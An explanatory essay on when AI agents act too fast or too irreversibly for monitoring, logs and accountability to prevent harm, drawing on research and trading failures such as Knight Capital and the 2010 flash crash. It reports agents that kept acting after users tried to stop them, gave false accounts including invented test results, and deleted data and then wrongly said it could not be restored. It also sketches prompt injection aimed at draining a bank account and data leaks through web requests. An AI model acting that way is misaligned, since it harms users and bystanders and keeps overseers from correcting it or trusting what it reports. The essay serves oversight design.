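# AI agent actions too fast or too final for oversight by monitoring and accountability

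## What is accountability-based oversight of AI agents, and how is it meant to prevent harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a bank's payment interface, with little human direction of each step. Under accountability-based oversight, people let agents act, monitor what they do, trace each action to someone responsible, and correct or penalise whatever goes wrong. Employers supervise staff and regulators supervise traders in a similar way. The advantage is that nobody has to approve each step, so the user keeps the time that the agent saves. However, this approach depends on someone still being able to do something useful with what they learn, and some actions may finish too quickly for that or do damage that nobody can reverse.

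Suppose the owner of a small company tells an agent to pay the invoices in her inbox. The agent finds one for €4,000 from a regular supplier and sends the bank a transfer request. The owner knows what she asked for and what the agent reports back, but unless she checks, she does not know which email the agent relied on or which account number it copied. The deployer (the company or person who runs an agent, for itself or for users) can see the most, because the instruction, the email and the transfer request all pass through its systems. The bank receives only the request to move €4,000 from one account to another, without the instruction or the email, and by default nothing in the request shows that an agent sent it.

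Suppose the invoice is a forgery and the account number belongs to a fraudster. The deployer has the email but no particular reason to doubt it. The bank may have had complaints about the receiving account but does not have the email. The owner would probably recognise the supplier's real account number, but she isn't checking the payment.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Attribution, which is narrower, means tracing an action to the agent that took it and to the people or companies responsible for that agent. A bank that knows agents make a tenth of its transfers has visibility into their use, but it may not know whose agent made a particular transfer.

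### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The 2024 paper assesses three kinds of measure. An agent identifier is a marker that the deployer attaches to some of an agent's outputs so that recipients can tell that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a transfer request. Chan and colleagues leave open which outputs should carry the marker, who should be able to read it, and whether it should single out one agent. The identifier can also link to an "agent card", a file describing the underlying model and its past incidents, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator with many complaints about a scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

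Accountability also requires linking the agent to a legally responsible person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. Someone authenticates a legal identity and links it to the agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action. The login tokens that online services already use partly do this, but only within one service, so they cannot connect what an agent did at a bank with what it did on a marketplace.

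Deployed agents fell short of this at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI, so the bank in the example would often have to guess whether it was dealing with one. The index also found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. It relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so a company with a blank entry may have the safeguard but not have published it.

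Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks whatever looks wrong. The deployer and the bank can each monitor the traffic they see. Software has to do most of the checking because people could not keep up with the speed and number of actions. Chan, in a shorter post also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggests flagging transfers above a set amount for the user's review. The 2024 paper describes pausing a flagged action until the deployer has verified that the user approves, as banks do when they suspect fraud. Such a pause is a form of approval before the action, which is the main alternative to monitoring, so the two approaches overlap. Monitoring can also cover many agents at once, which matters because one agent moving money quickly may be harmless when thousands doing the same would crash a market.

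None of this requires stored records. A messaging service can delete an abusive message as soon as it appears and keep no copy. When Chan and colleagues were writing, some cloud companies already offered certain customers language models on similar terms.

Activity logs record some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs, and possibly its intermediate reasoning and use of memory. An investigator would want both the deployer's log, which would show the forged email and the transfer that followed, and the bank's, which would show the transfer and perhaps where the money went next. Keeping more detailed logs, or keeping them for longer, costs more money and reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to be kept after the agent stops operating, because some harm only appears later. Google's "no-logging" service at the time kept records for 72 hours, but a forged invoice would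 more likely be discovered weeks later, when the real supplier asks for the money.

### Stopping, deterring and repairing

Information of this sort can reduce harm in three ways, and they fail for different reasons.

Oversight can prevent harm by stopping an action that is under way. The 2025 infrastructure paper proposes an "oversight layer" that combines a monitor, which detects when an agent needs outside intervention, with an interface through which a user, a manager or a trusted automated system can reject the action. Its example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and treats as instructions, in this case to drain the user's bank account. Stopping an action only works if the response time is shorter than the time to harm. The response time is the time needed to notice a harmful action, decide what to do and make the stop take effect. The time to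 harm runs from the first observable sign to the point when nobody can prevent the damage.

Deterrence works before any harm is done, because people act on the consequences they expect. A deployer that expects a bad payment to be traceable and to cost it money has a reason to test its agent properly beforehand. A criminal who expects investigators to identify him may not try. Deterrence depends much more on identifying who is responsible than on acting quickly, so a penalty can still deter even if it comes months after the harm.

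The threat of penalties has to fall on people and companies. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fining or confining one would deter it. Often the agent also lacks the competence to do the task well, which no incentive can fix. Kolt would instead hold liable the actors who design, operate and use agents, and would divide the liability according to who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Their payment would compensate the victim and give the next deployer a reason to take care. This may not work in practice, since some of those responsible may be beyond reach or unable to pay.

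Repair takes place after an agent has caused harm. A bank can void a fraudulent transfer, an administrator can carry out a rollback (restoring a system to a saved earlier state), and a court can order compensation. Logs help by showing what there is to undo. The infrastructure paper cites US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges, but it also notes that if undoing is easy, developers and users have less reason to supervise their agents, and whoever runs the repair system bears the consequences of their carelessness. Better repair can therefore weaken deterrence. Some actions cannot be undone at all. For physical harm by a robot, Chan and colleagues think prevention or compensation may be more appropriate.

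Speed and irreversibility therefore weaken oversight in different ways. An action can be too fast to stop but still repairable, as when a bank voids a transfer that it had no time to block. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without a burden or delay that those affected could not bear, but if it is slow, there may still be hours in which to stop it. When an action is both too fast to stop and irreversible, only deterrence and compensation remain, and deterrence has already failed once the action occurs.

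### Why a log is not yet accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they must be possible even if the forum imposes none in a given case. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition carries over well to AI agents. Under it, good records and transparency are not enough to make a system accountable, because they do not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

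By this test, a log on the deployer's server only provides evidence for accountability. The deployer is accountable for how its agent handled the forged invoice when, say, a regulator can demand the log, ask why the agent accepted a changed account number, find fault with the answer and fine the company. The relationship is incomplete if the regulator can read the log but not question anyone, or can ask questions but neither impose a consequence nor prompt anyone else to. A person or company has to answer for the agent's actions, because the agent cannot easily take the actor's place. It may well output an explanation when asked, but for the reasons Kolt gives, it is hard to see what would count as a consequence for it.

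It is often unclear who should be held to account. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to tell who did what. The developer of the model, whoever built the tools around it, the deployer, the owner and the bank all had a part in the €4,000 transfer. One strategy Bovens discusses is to hold an organisation to account as a single body, so that the forum does not have to find the guilty employee. This helps within the deployer's organisation, but it does not settle how to divide the blame between the deployer and an owner who told an agent to pay whatever was in her inbox.

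Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective. The actor answers after the fact, although many actors anticipate the judgement and adjust their conduct in advance, which is how accountability deters. "Control" is his wider term, and it includes orders, laws and other ways of directing conduct beforehand. A filter that blocks a transfer is control in this sense, since it works without anyone having to justify their conduct. Accountability-based oversight of agents is therefore somewhat broader than accountability as he defines it, because it includes stopping actions in real time.

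### What visibility cannot do

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, without a human in the loop, an agent may take several consequential actions in rapid succession and have significant effects before a human notices. They also note that monitoring finds only the problems that the deployer can identify on the spot, because it requires an immediate decision about whether to flag something. They expect it to work best for clear rules about forbidden activities, tool limits, leaks of sensitive data, and usage caps.

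The forged invoice breaks no rule of that kind. The owner asked for the payment, the agent had permission to make it, and €4,000 may well be below the review threshold. The paper also allows for flagging anomalies, and a new account number for an old supplier is an anomaly. But someone then has to decide quickly whether the supplier has simply changed banks. Chan makes the general point in his post that monitoring is most effective when a person or a program can swiftly assess the flagged behaviour and work out what to do. A later review of the logs may find what monitoring missed, but only after the money has gone.

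The measures also work best when the user reaches the agent through a separate deployer. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware is both user and deployer, and nobody else sees everything the agent does. Banks and other services could turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer, but an agent might get round this by using the bank's ordinary website as a customer would. Requiring more disclosure also raises privacy concerns, because detailed information about an agent that handles much of someone's business is close to being information about that person.

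These limits come from reasoning about how agents work. The 2024 paper analyses possible designs, reports no experiment, and does not recommend adopting the measures immediately. It leaves open the empirical question of how often, and for which kinds of action, a harmful action would happen too fast for a competent monitor to stop. It does state that visibility alone is not sufficient. Kolt similarly writes that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them, though he grants in a footnote that monitoring may itself change how agents behave.

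The usual alternatives apply before the action takes effect. Pre-approval means that an agent may not carry out a given action until a person or an independent check has allowed it. For the invoice, the owner would see the amount, payee and account number, and the money would move only after she agreed. A hard limit is a restriction, such as a withheld permission or a spending cap, that something outside the model enforces and the agent cannot waive. The bank might refuse every agent payment to an account that the owner has not registered in advance, however convincing the invoice.

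## When is an action too fast to stop or too costly to undo?

Written out in full, the condition for stopping a harmful action in time is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time to harm

A slow step anywhere on the left can break the condition. A monitor that flags a bad payment within a tenth of a second achieves little if the alert sits unread for an hour, or if the person who reads it doesn't know how to cut off the agent's access.

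Suppose a company's agent starts sending wrongful payments of $5,000 each, two per second. Stopping it takes three minutes: one minute for an alert to reach an employee, ninety seconds for her to work out that the payments are wrong, and thirty seconds for the bank to block the agent. In that time, the agent sends 360 payments worth $1.8 million. If the banks can recall 80% of the money, the company recovers $1.44 million and permanently loses $360,000.

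If each payment settles within a second, nobody could have stopped the first one, but the employee did stop the 361st. Oversight in this case therefore limits the harm instead of preventing it. The permanent loss is the rate of loss multiplied by the response time and by the share that nobody recovers ($10,000 × 180 × 0.2). Halving the response time saves as much as raising the recall rate from 80% to 90%, since either leaves a loss of $180,000. To limit the loss to $10,000 at the original recall rate, the company would have to stop the agent within five seconds. A person can't do that reliably, though an automatic cut-off might. A spending cap would limit the loss however slow the response was.

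The formula is somewhat too optimistic, because the recall rate depends on time. The company can probably get back most of the money it sent to regular suppliers by mistake whenever it asks, but a fraudster will be moving the money on during those three minutes.

An attempt to stop an agent may also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases in which the user's intervention had no effect on a process already under way, and cases in which the agent kept acting while people tried to stop it. Some of those agents were sending out people and equipment. They sent more with each cycle they completed before they were stopped, and stopping them did not recall what they had already sent.

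Detection can also be slow because users often rely on what the agent reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. People are more likely to write up bad cases, so I wouldn't read these as rates for agents in general.

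### What decides whether someone can undo an action

Irreversibility is a matter of degree and depends on more than the command, so commands can't be sorted into reversible and irreversible just by whether they edit or delete.

Formal definitions of reversibility allow for degrees. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if a second action can exactly cancel its effect on the world, and compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. It calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating would be prohibitively costly. What counts as prohibitive depends on who bears the cost. A week spent rebuilding records may do little harm to a large bank but would close a small shop.

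*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets the first requirement but does not help with the third, just as deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it.

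Their experiments show that how cleanly an edit can be undone depends on what happens to the file afterwards. In one, an agent edits a text file after the researchers have saved a copy. Restoring the copy recovers the original file exactly if nobody has touched it since the agent's edit. But if a colleague has since changed a different paragraph, restoring the copy also erases the colleague's work, as happened with all four test files. A more careful method, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

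Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain form field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The researchers set up the browsers differently, so the browser software may not explain the difference. The tests were small, used made-up files, and were chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, so they show that one command can have quite different consequences but not how often it does.

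Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make a related distinction for regulated work. Drafts and pending records are easy to roll back, but payments and final submissions are hard to undo, and reversing a completed filing may take a formal cancellation or an appeal. They also say that reversibility doesn't depend on who authorised the action, which seems right. If the owner in the forged-invoice case had approved the payment herself, the money would have been just as hard to recover. But they call reversibility a property of the action itself, and the file and browser experiments suggest that this is too simple unless "the action" includes its circumstances.

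The risk of a command also depends on the instructions passed with it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore rates a tool and its instructions together, since a bulk delete with a filter might remove three old drafts and the same command without one might remove everything. Commands that don't look destructive can also cause losses. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports 1,579 trials with data loss. In 63 of them, no command that the researchers' scoring program recognised as destructive had succeeded. Ordinary writes and server-wide commands caused all but one of these losses. A filter built on the same list of commands would therefore have had something to catch in 96% of the losses and missed the rest.

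Researchers also label the same action differently. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) classifies adding text to a file as irreversible, alongside deleting an email. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a private copy of the file before such additions. Of 59 recorded cases, 15 met their conditions for saving a copy, and the simulation restored all 15 files exactly. I think both labels are defensible, because "irreversible" assumes that no earlier copy exists, and Waghmare and Sufi's method creates one.

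Actions are often hard to undo because they involve other people. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a "rewind" tool for agents' changes, warns that bank transfers and actions outside a firm's own systems are harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, explains that the agent does not own a payment or message once it has gone out. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

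An action that can't be undone may harm someone who had nothing to do with the agent. In a case from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an agent was testing what it could do with a booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. The mistake embarrassed the user and left the other member permanently without their place on the list.

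An undo function may not do what the user expects. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism on real work and counted 45 failures and 54 partial recoveries, which leaves at most 29 full recoveries. One user of Aider, a coding agent, ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and lost his own unsaved changes as well. Successful recoveries probably produce fewer posts, so the true success rate is likely higher.

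An agent can also wrongly report that an action is irreversible. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and told him that nobody could restore it. According to IT Brew, saved checkpoints reversed the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

### Combining speed and reversibility

An action is "fast" here if it causes harm before the people overseeing it can respond. The same action can therefore be fast for a company that reads its alerts each morning and slow for one that has somebody on duty.

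| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | An agent overwrites a price list in one second. An earlier version exists and nobody has used the new prices. | An agent emails a confidential file to the wrong customer, who opens it at once. |
| **Slow** | An agent mislabels a few support tickets a day for a week. The system keeps every earlier label. | On Monday an agent books a contractor to shred a paper archive on Friday. |

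Accountability-based oversight works fairly well for the price list and the tickets, because someone can fix the mistake after noticing it. It can also work for the shredding if somebody checks the booking before Friday. It cannot stop the confidential email or take it back.

An action can move to a different cell over time, because reversible actions often become harder to undo the longer they go undetected. If the shop sells at the wrong prices for a day before anyone notices, restoring the price list does not undo the sales. The mislabelled tickets become harder to correct once staff have closed cases based on the labels.

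### Harm from steps that look harmless

A series of steps can be irreversible even when each step is reversible on its own. Suppose an agent that needs to free up space on a server deletes an old backup, which does no harm because the live database is intact. It then rewrites the database in a more compact format, which is normally safe because there is a backup. If the rewrite corrupts the data, there is no longer a backup to restore. A reviewer who considered each type of step separately would have judged both to be normally reversible.

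*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action in a sequence narrows the corrections available later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of action, mainly by reversibility. Two kinds at the top of the ranking change what can happen next: altering permissions or infrastructure, and creating further agents or giving them credentials. The paper also warns that several sub-agents can together carry out an action that none could carry out alone, so checking each agent's permissions separately may not reveal the danger.

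Private data often leaks through actions that each look like reading. An agent reads a private file, which changes nothing, and then loads a web page. If it puts the file's contents into the address it requests, whoever runs the site has them. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that evaluates the whole session. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

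They applied the guard to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in benchmark tests, some of which included attacks. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have done so in 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine approval requests on top of 1,895. Because this was a replay of old records, it cannot show what the agents would have done after a pause or whether a user would have refused.

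Slow, diffuse harms escape oversight for a different reason. No single action looks wrong, so nothing prompts anyone to respond, even though there may be months to do so. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of agents that edit encyclopedias and other web pages at scale and make what people read less diverse. Each edit could be accurate and easy to reverse, and a deployer could read all of its own logs without finding the harm, which comes from the combined effect of many deployers' agents. This is a version of Bovens's problem of many hands, involving companies that may not know of each other.

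Stopping the agent faster would not help here. Requiring approval before each edit probably wouldn't either, since a reasonable person would approve most of them. Someone would have to measure the overall effect, and broad visibility into how people use agents is more useful for that than tracing one action to its source. Stein notes that structural risks of this kind are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised, so there is less reason to worry about them than about mistaken payments.

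### Which agents need the closest monitoring

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, proposed a way of setting priorities in September 2025. According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, how robust an agent's real-time monitoring needs to be depends on three factors:

- **Stakes** are how serious a failure could be. Handling sensitive financial data is high-stakes, and scheduling or summarising is usually low-stakes.
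- **Reversibility** is how easily someone can correct a failure after the agent has acted. The report lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible.
- **Affordances** are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools, or keeps memory between sessions, can fail in more ways than one that follows a fixed workflow.

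The paying agent in the invented example takes high-stakes actions that are hard to reverse. Its affordances could be narrow or broad. If it can only pay invoices from a fixed list in a fixed order, a monitor can look for the few possible failures. If it can also read email, search the web and decide whom to pay, the monitor must cover many more possible failures.

Speed is not one of the three factors, and I think it should be. The shredding contract and the confidential email might have the same stakes and be equally irreversible, yet monitoring has four days to catch the contract and no time to catch the email. When an action is fast, high stakes and poor reversibility make detection more necessary but no more likely to succeed. Partnership on AI partly addresses this by asking for controls before and during actions, and across steps. It also concedes that monitoring may cost about as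 much as deploying the agent, and that a badly tuned system could overwhelm the people who read its alerts.

The list of irreversible actions is also rather coarse. Overwriting a file that has a full version history matters much less than overwriting the only copy. Still, a deployer that doesn't know whether a backup works is probably wise to assume it doesn't.

### How common are irreversible actions?

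The largest direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

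0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. At that rate, a service whose agents made a million calls a day would take 8,000 irreversible actions a day, or about 2.9 million a year. Most would presumably be correct and intended, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. But if one in a thousand were a serious mistake, there would still be eight serious mistakes a day.

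Anthropic does not report how many of the irreversible calls had a human in the loop. If the 27% of calls without one were spread evenly, about 2,160 of the 8,000 irreversible calls would have had nobody involved. The number would be smaller if people watch irreversible actions more closely than others, as they may. It could also be larger, because Anthropic found that its method often detected human involvement where there was none, and so treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds. A human "in the loop" does not necessarily approve each step, since experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent more often let it run and interrupt when necessary.

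There are several reasons to be careful with the 0.8%:

- Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the labelling. The company checked it against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the customers' data directly.
- The method judged each call separately, so it would miss the deleted backup followed by the corrupted database.
- The sample covers one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic also could not separate real actions from tests, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.
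- Counting calls gives more weight to agents that make many of them. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task.

That last problem could matter a lot. If an agent reads 200 documents and then sends one email for each task, only about 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but every task ends with an action nobody can undo. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action would be more informative than the share of calls, but Anthropic could not reliably link its customers' calls into sessions.

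Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar calls for risk, from 1 to 10. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2, although it had one of the highest scores for autonomy, at 7.7. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were executed, and it treats the scores as rough comparisons. Only a few groups combined high risk with high autonomy, but Anthropic expects them to become more common.

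Use of agents is also growing. In a later report on about 400,000 coding sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic says the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. If the share of actions that are irreversible stays constant, the number of irreversible actions doubles when activity doubles.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 agent tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. He had a language model sort them into tools that read, tools that analyse, and tools that act on something outside the agent. Action tools made up 36% of the tools published. Their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer. The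 number of servers with tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

However, Stein measured downloads rather than use. He had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and he counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. He also did not measure reversibility, which he suggests for future work. His data count both editing a file and sending cryptocurrency as actions, so the 65% shows that developers are increasingly giving agents the means to change things, but not how many of the changes would be permanent.

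Waghmare and Sufi's newer registry, from November 2026, does classify tools by reversibility, but it covers only 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It labels 62.1% as having no effect, 7.3% as hard to recover from, 21.5% as irreversible, and the rest as restorable or compensable. The 62.1% is close to Stein's 64% for reading and analysing tools combined. More than half of the tools that do change something, 115 of 203, are labelled irreversible.

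These labels are drafts and were only weakly checked. One of the two authors reviewed a sample with help from an AI system. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The registry also counts any intended message to an outsider as irreversible, even a trivial one.

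The 21.5% and 0.8% figures measure different things. A registry counts a tool for deleting accounts once and a tool for reading files once, even if agents call the second thousands of times as often. Many agents may have tools that take irreversible actions but seldom use them. If so, an agent's permissions are a poor guide to what it usually does, though a better guide to what it could do if something went wrong.

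## What do automated financial trades show about harm that outruns supervision?

Financial firms let software take fast, costly actions long before language models existed, and regulators have investigated the failures in detail. Trading meets most of the conditions for accountability-based oversight. Firms keep records of their orders, exchanges know which broker sent them, and regulators can demand explanations and impose fines. If supervisors still respond too late there, better visibility alone probably won't be enough for AI agents. The trading software followed fixed rules, so these cases are evidence about speed but not about how an agent decides what to do.

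### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), attributes the router's failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

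The old code, called Power Peg, used a running count of the shares traded to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software, which left Power Peg with no way to stop. Nobody retested it after the change.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July its staff copied the new code to SMARS's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one of them. No second person checked the work. On 1 August events ran as follows:

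- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete, but nothing passed this on to SMARS.
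- **The next 45 minutes.** Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back. It ultimately lost over $460 million. Within a week, a group of investors had to put $400 million into the company to keep it in business.

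Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. Even if staff had responded quickly and disconnected the router within five minutes of the opening, the loss at that rate would still have been about $50 million.

Knight received the first email at 8:01, 89 minutes before the first of these trades. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding such messages into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the whole event, so the failure was partly one of attention. By 9:35, acting on the emails could only have reduced the loss.

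The trades could be traced to Knight immediately because the orders came from its own router, SMARS. Senior staff saw positions building up as the market opened but could not quickly see why. The positions appeared in an internal account that also held positions from other sources. The monitoring tool depended on people watching it, raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Tracing the trades to one neglected server took too long. Staff could have ended the losses without finding the server by disconnecting SMARS, but according to the SEC, they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

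Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have taken effect within about a second. If $2 million of positions had lost about 7% of their value, as Knight's eventually did, the loss would have been about $140,000. A limit that low might have interrupted legitimate trading on other days. The SEC criticized Knight more broadly for having no firm-wide threshold that automatically stopped orders.

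The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, more than 14 months after the event. The fine equaled about 70 seconds of Knight's losses at their average rate. Knight was trading with its own money, and the risk of losing it was already a much stronger reason to be careful than the prospect of a fine. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly generated quotes from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls. The fine may still have made other brokers more careful.

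### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated it together. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports their finding that a fund manager's algorithm was selling a large number of E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) in a market already under strain.

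The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The joint report found that its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means that a large order is easier to absorb, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the algorithm sold faster because volume had risen. By 2:45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000 contracts.

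At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to the futures industry body FIA, the exchange designed it to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. In a cascade, each sale pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. Traders can submit new orders during the pause. Prices stabilised after trading resumed, according to the joint report quoted in Drum (2010).

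In slides prepared that May, the SEC (2010) dates the rebound from the pause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the rally by giving traders time to enter, change and cancel orders. But CME has an interest in praising its own mechanism, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. The seller's trades are better evidence. The fund's algorithm kept running until 2:51, selling its remaining contracts, roughly 40,000, in about six minutes while the market was rising. The pause therefore seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, without requiring anyone to stop the seller or even know who it was.

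A human reviewer could hardly have made that decision in time. As Drum wrote that October, these events were no longer happening at human speeds. Finding out who was responsible took far longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the joint findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash, and those findings did not attribute the crash to market manipulation. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulation that they said had contributed to it.

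The pause also had limits. It applied only to the futures contract, and buying interest in many individual shares collapsed at about the same time. Some shares then traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices in the E-Mini soon returned to normal, but the market still had far fewer waiting orders than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

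### Rules that act before or during trading

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with access to an exchange, including when customers trade through them. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders before they reach the market if the orders would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, or if they look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them each year. A capital threshold that blocks orders automatically is an example of what is called a hard limit for AI agents.

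This rule required hard limits, and Knight had been subject to it for over a year when SMARS failed. The SEC (2013) describes the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had a signed certificate, and its compliance department had concluded that the firm met the requirements. But the department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. None of those controls set an effective limit. One capped order prices at 9.5% from the best available price, but it could not stop millions of duplicate orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply at all to the 212 orders that caused the trouble.

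The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018 under the MiFID II directive, add a kill function. Under the RTS 6 technical standard, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of orders before sending them. They must also have a control that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This control closely matches the Knight failure, because Power Peg was repeating orders that it had already filled.

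The kill function alone would have helped Knight less because it cancels waiting orders but does not reverse completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert.

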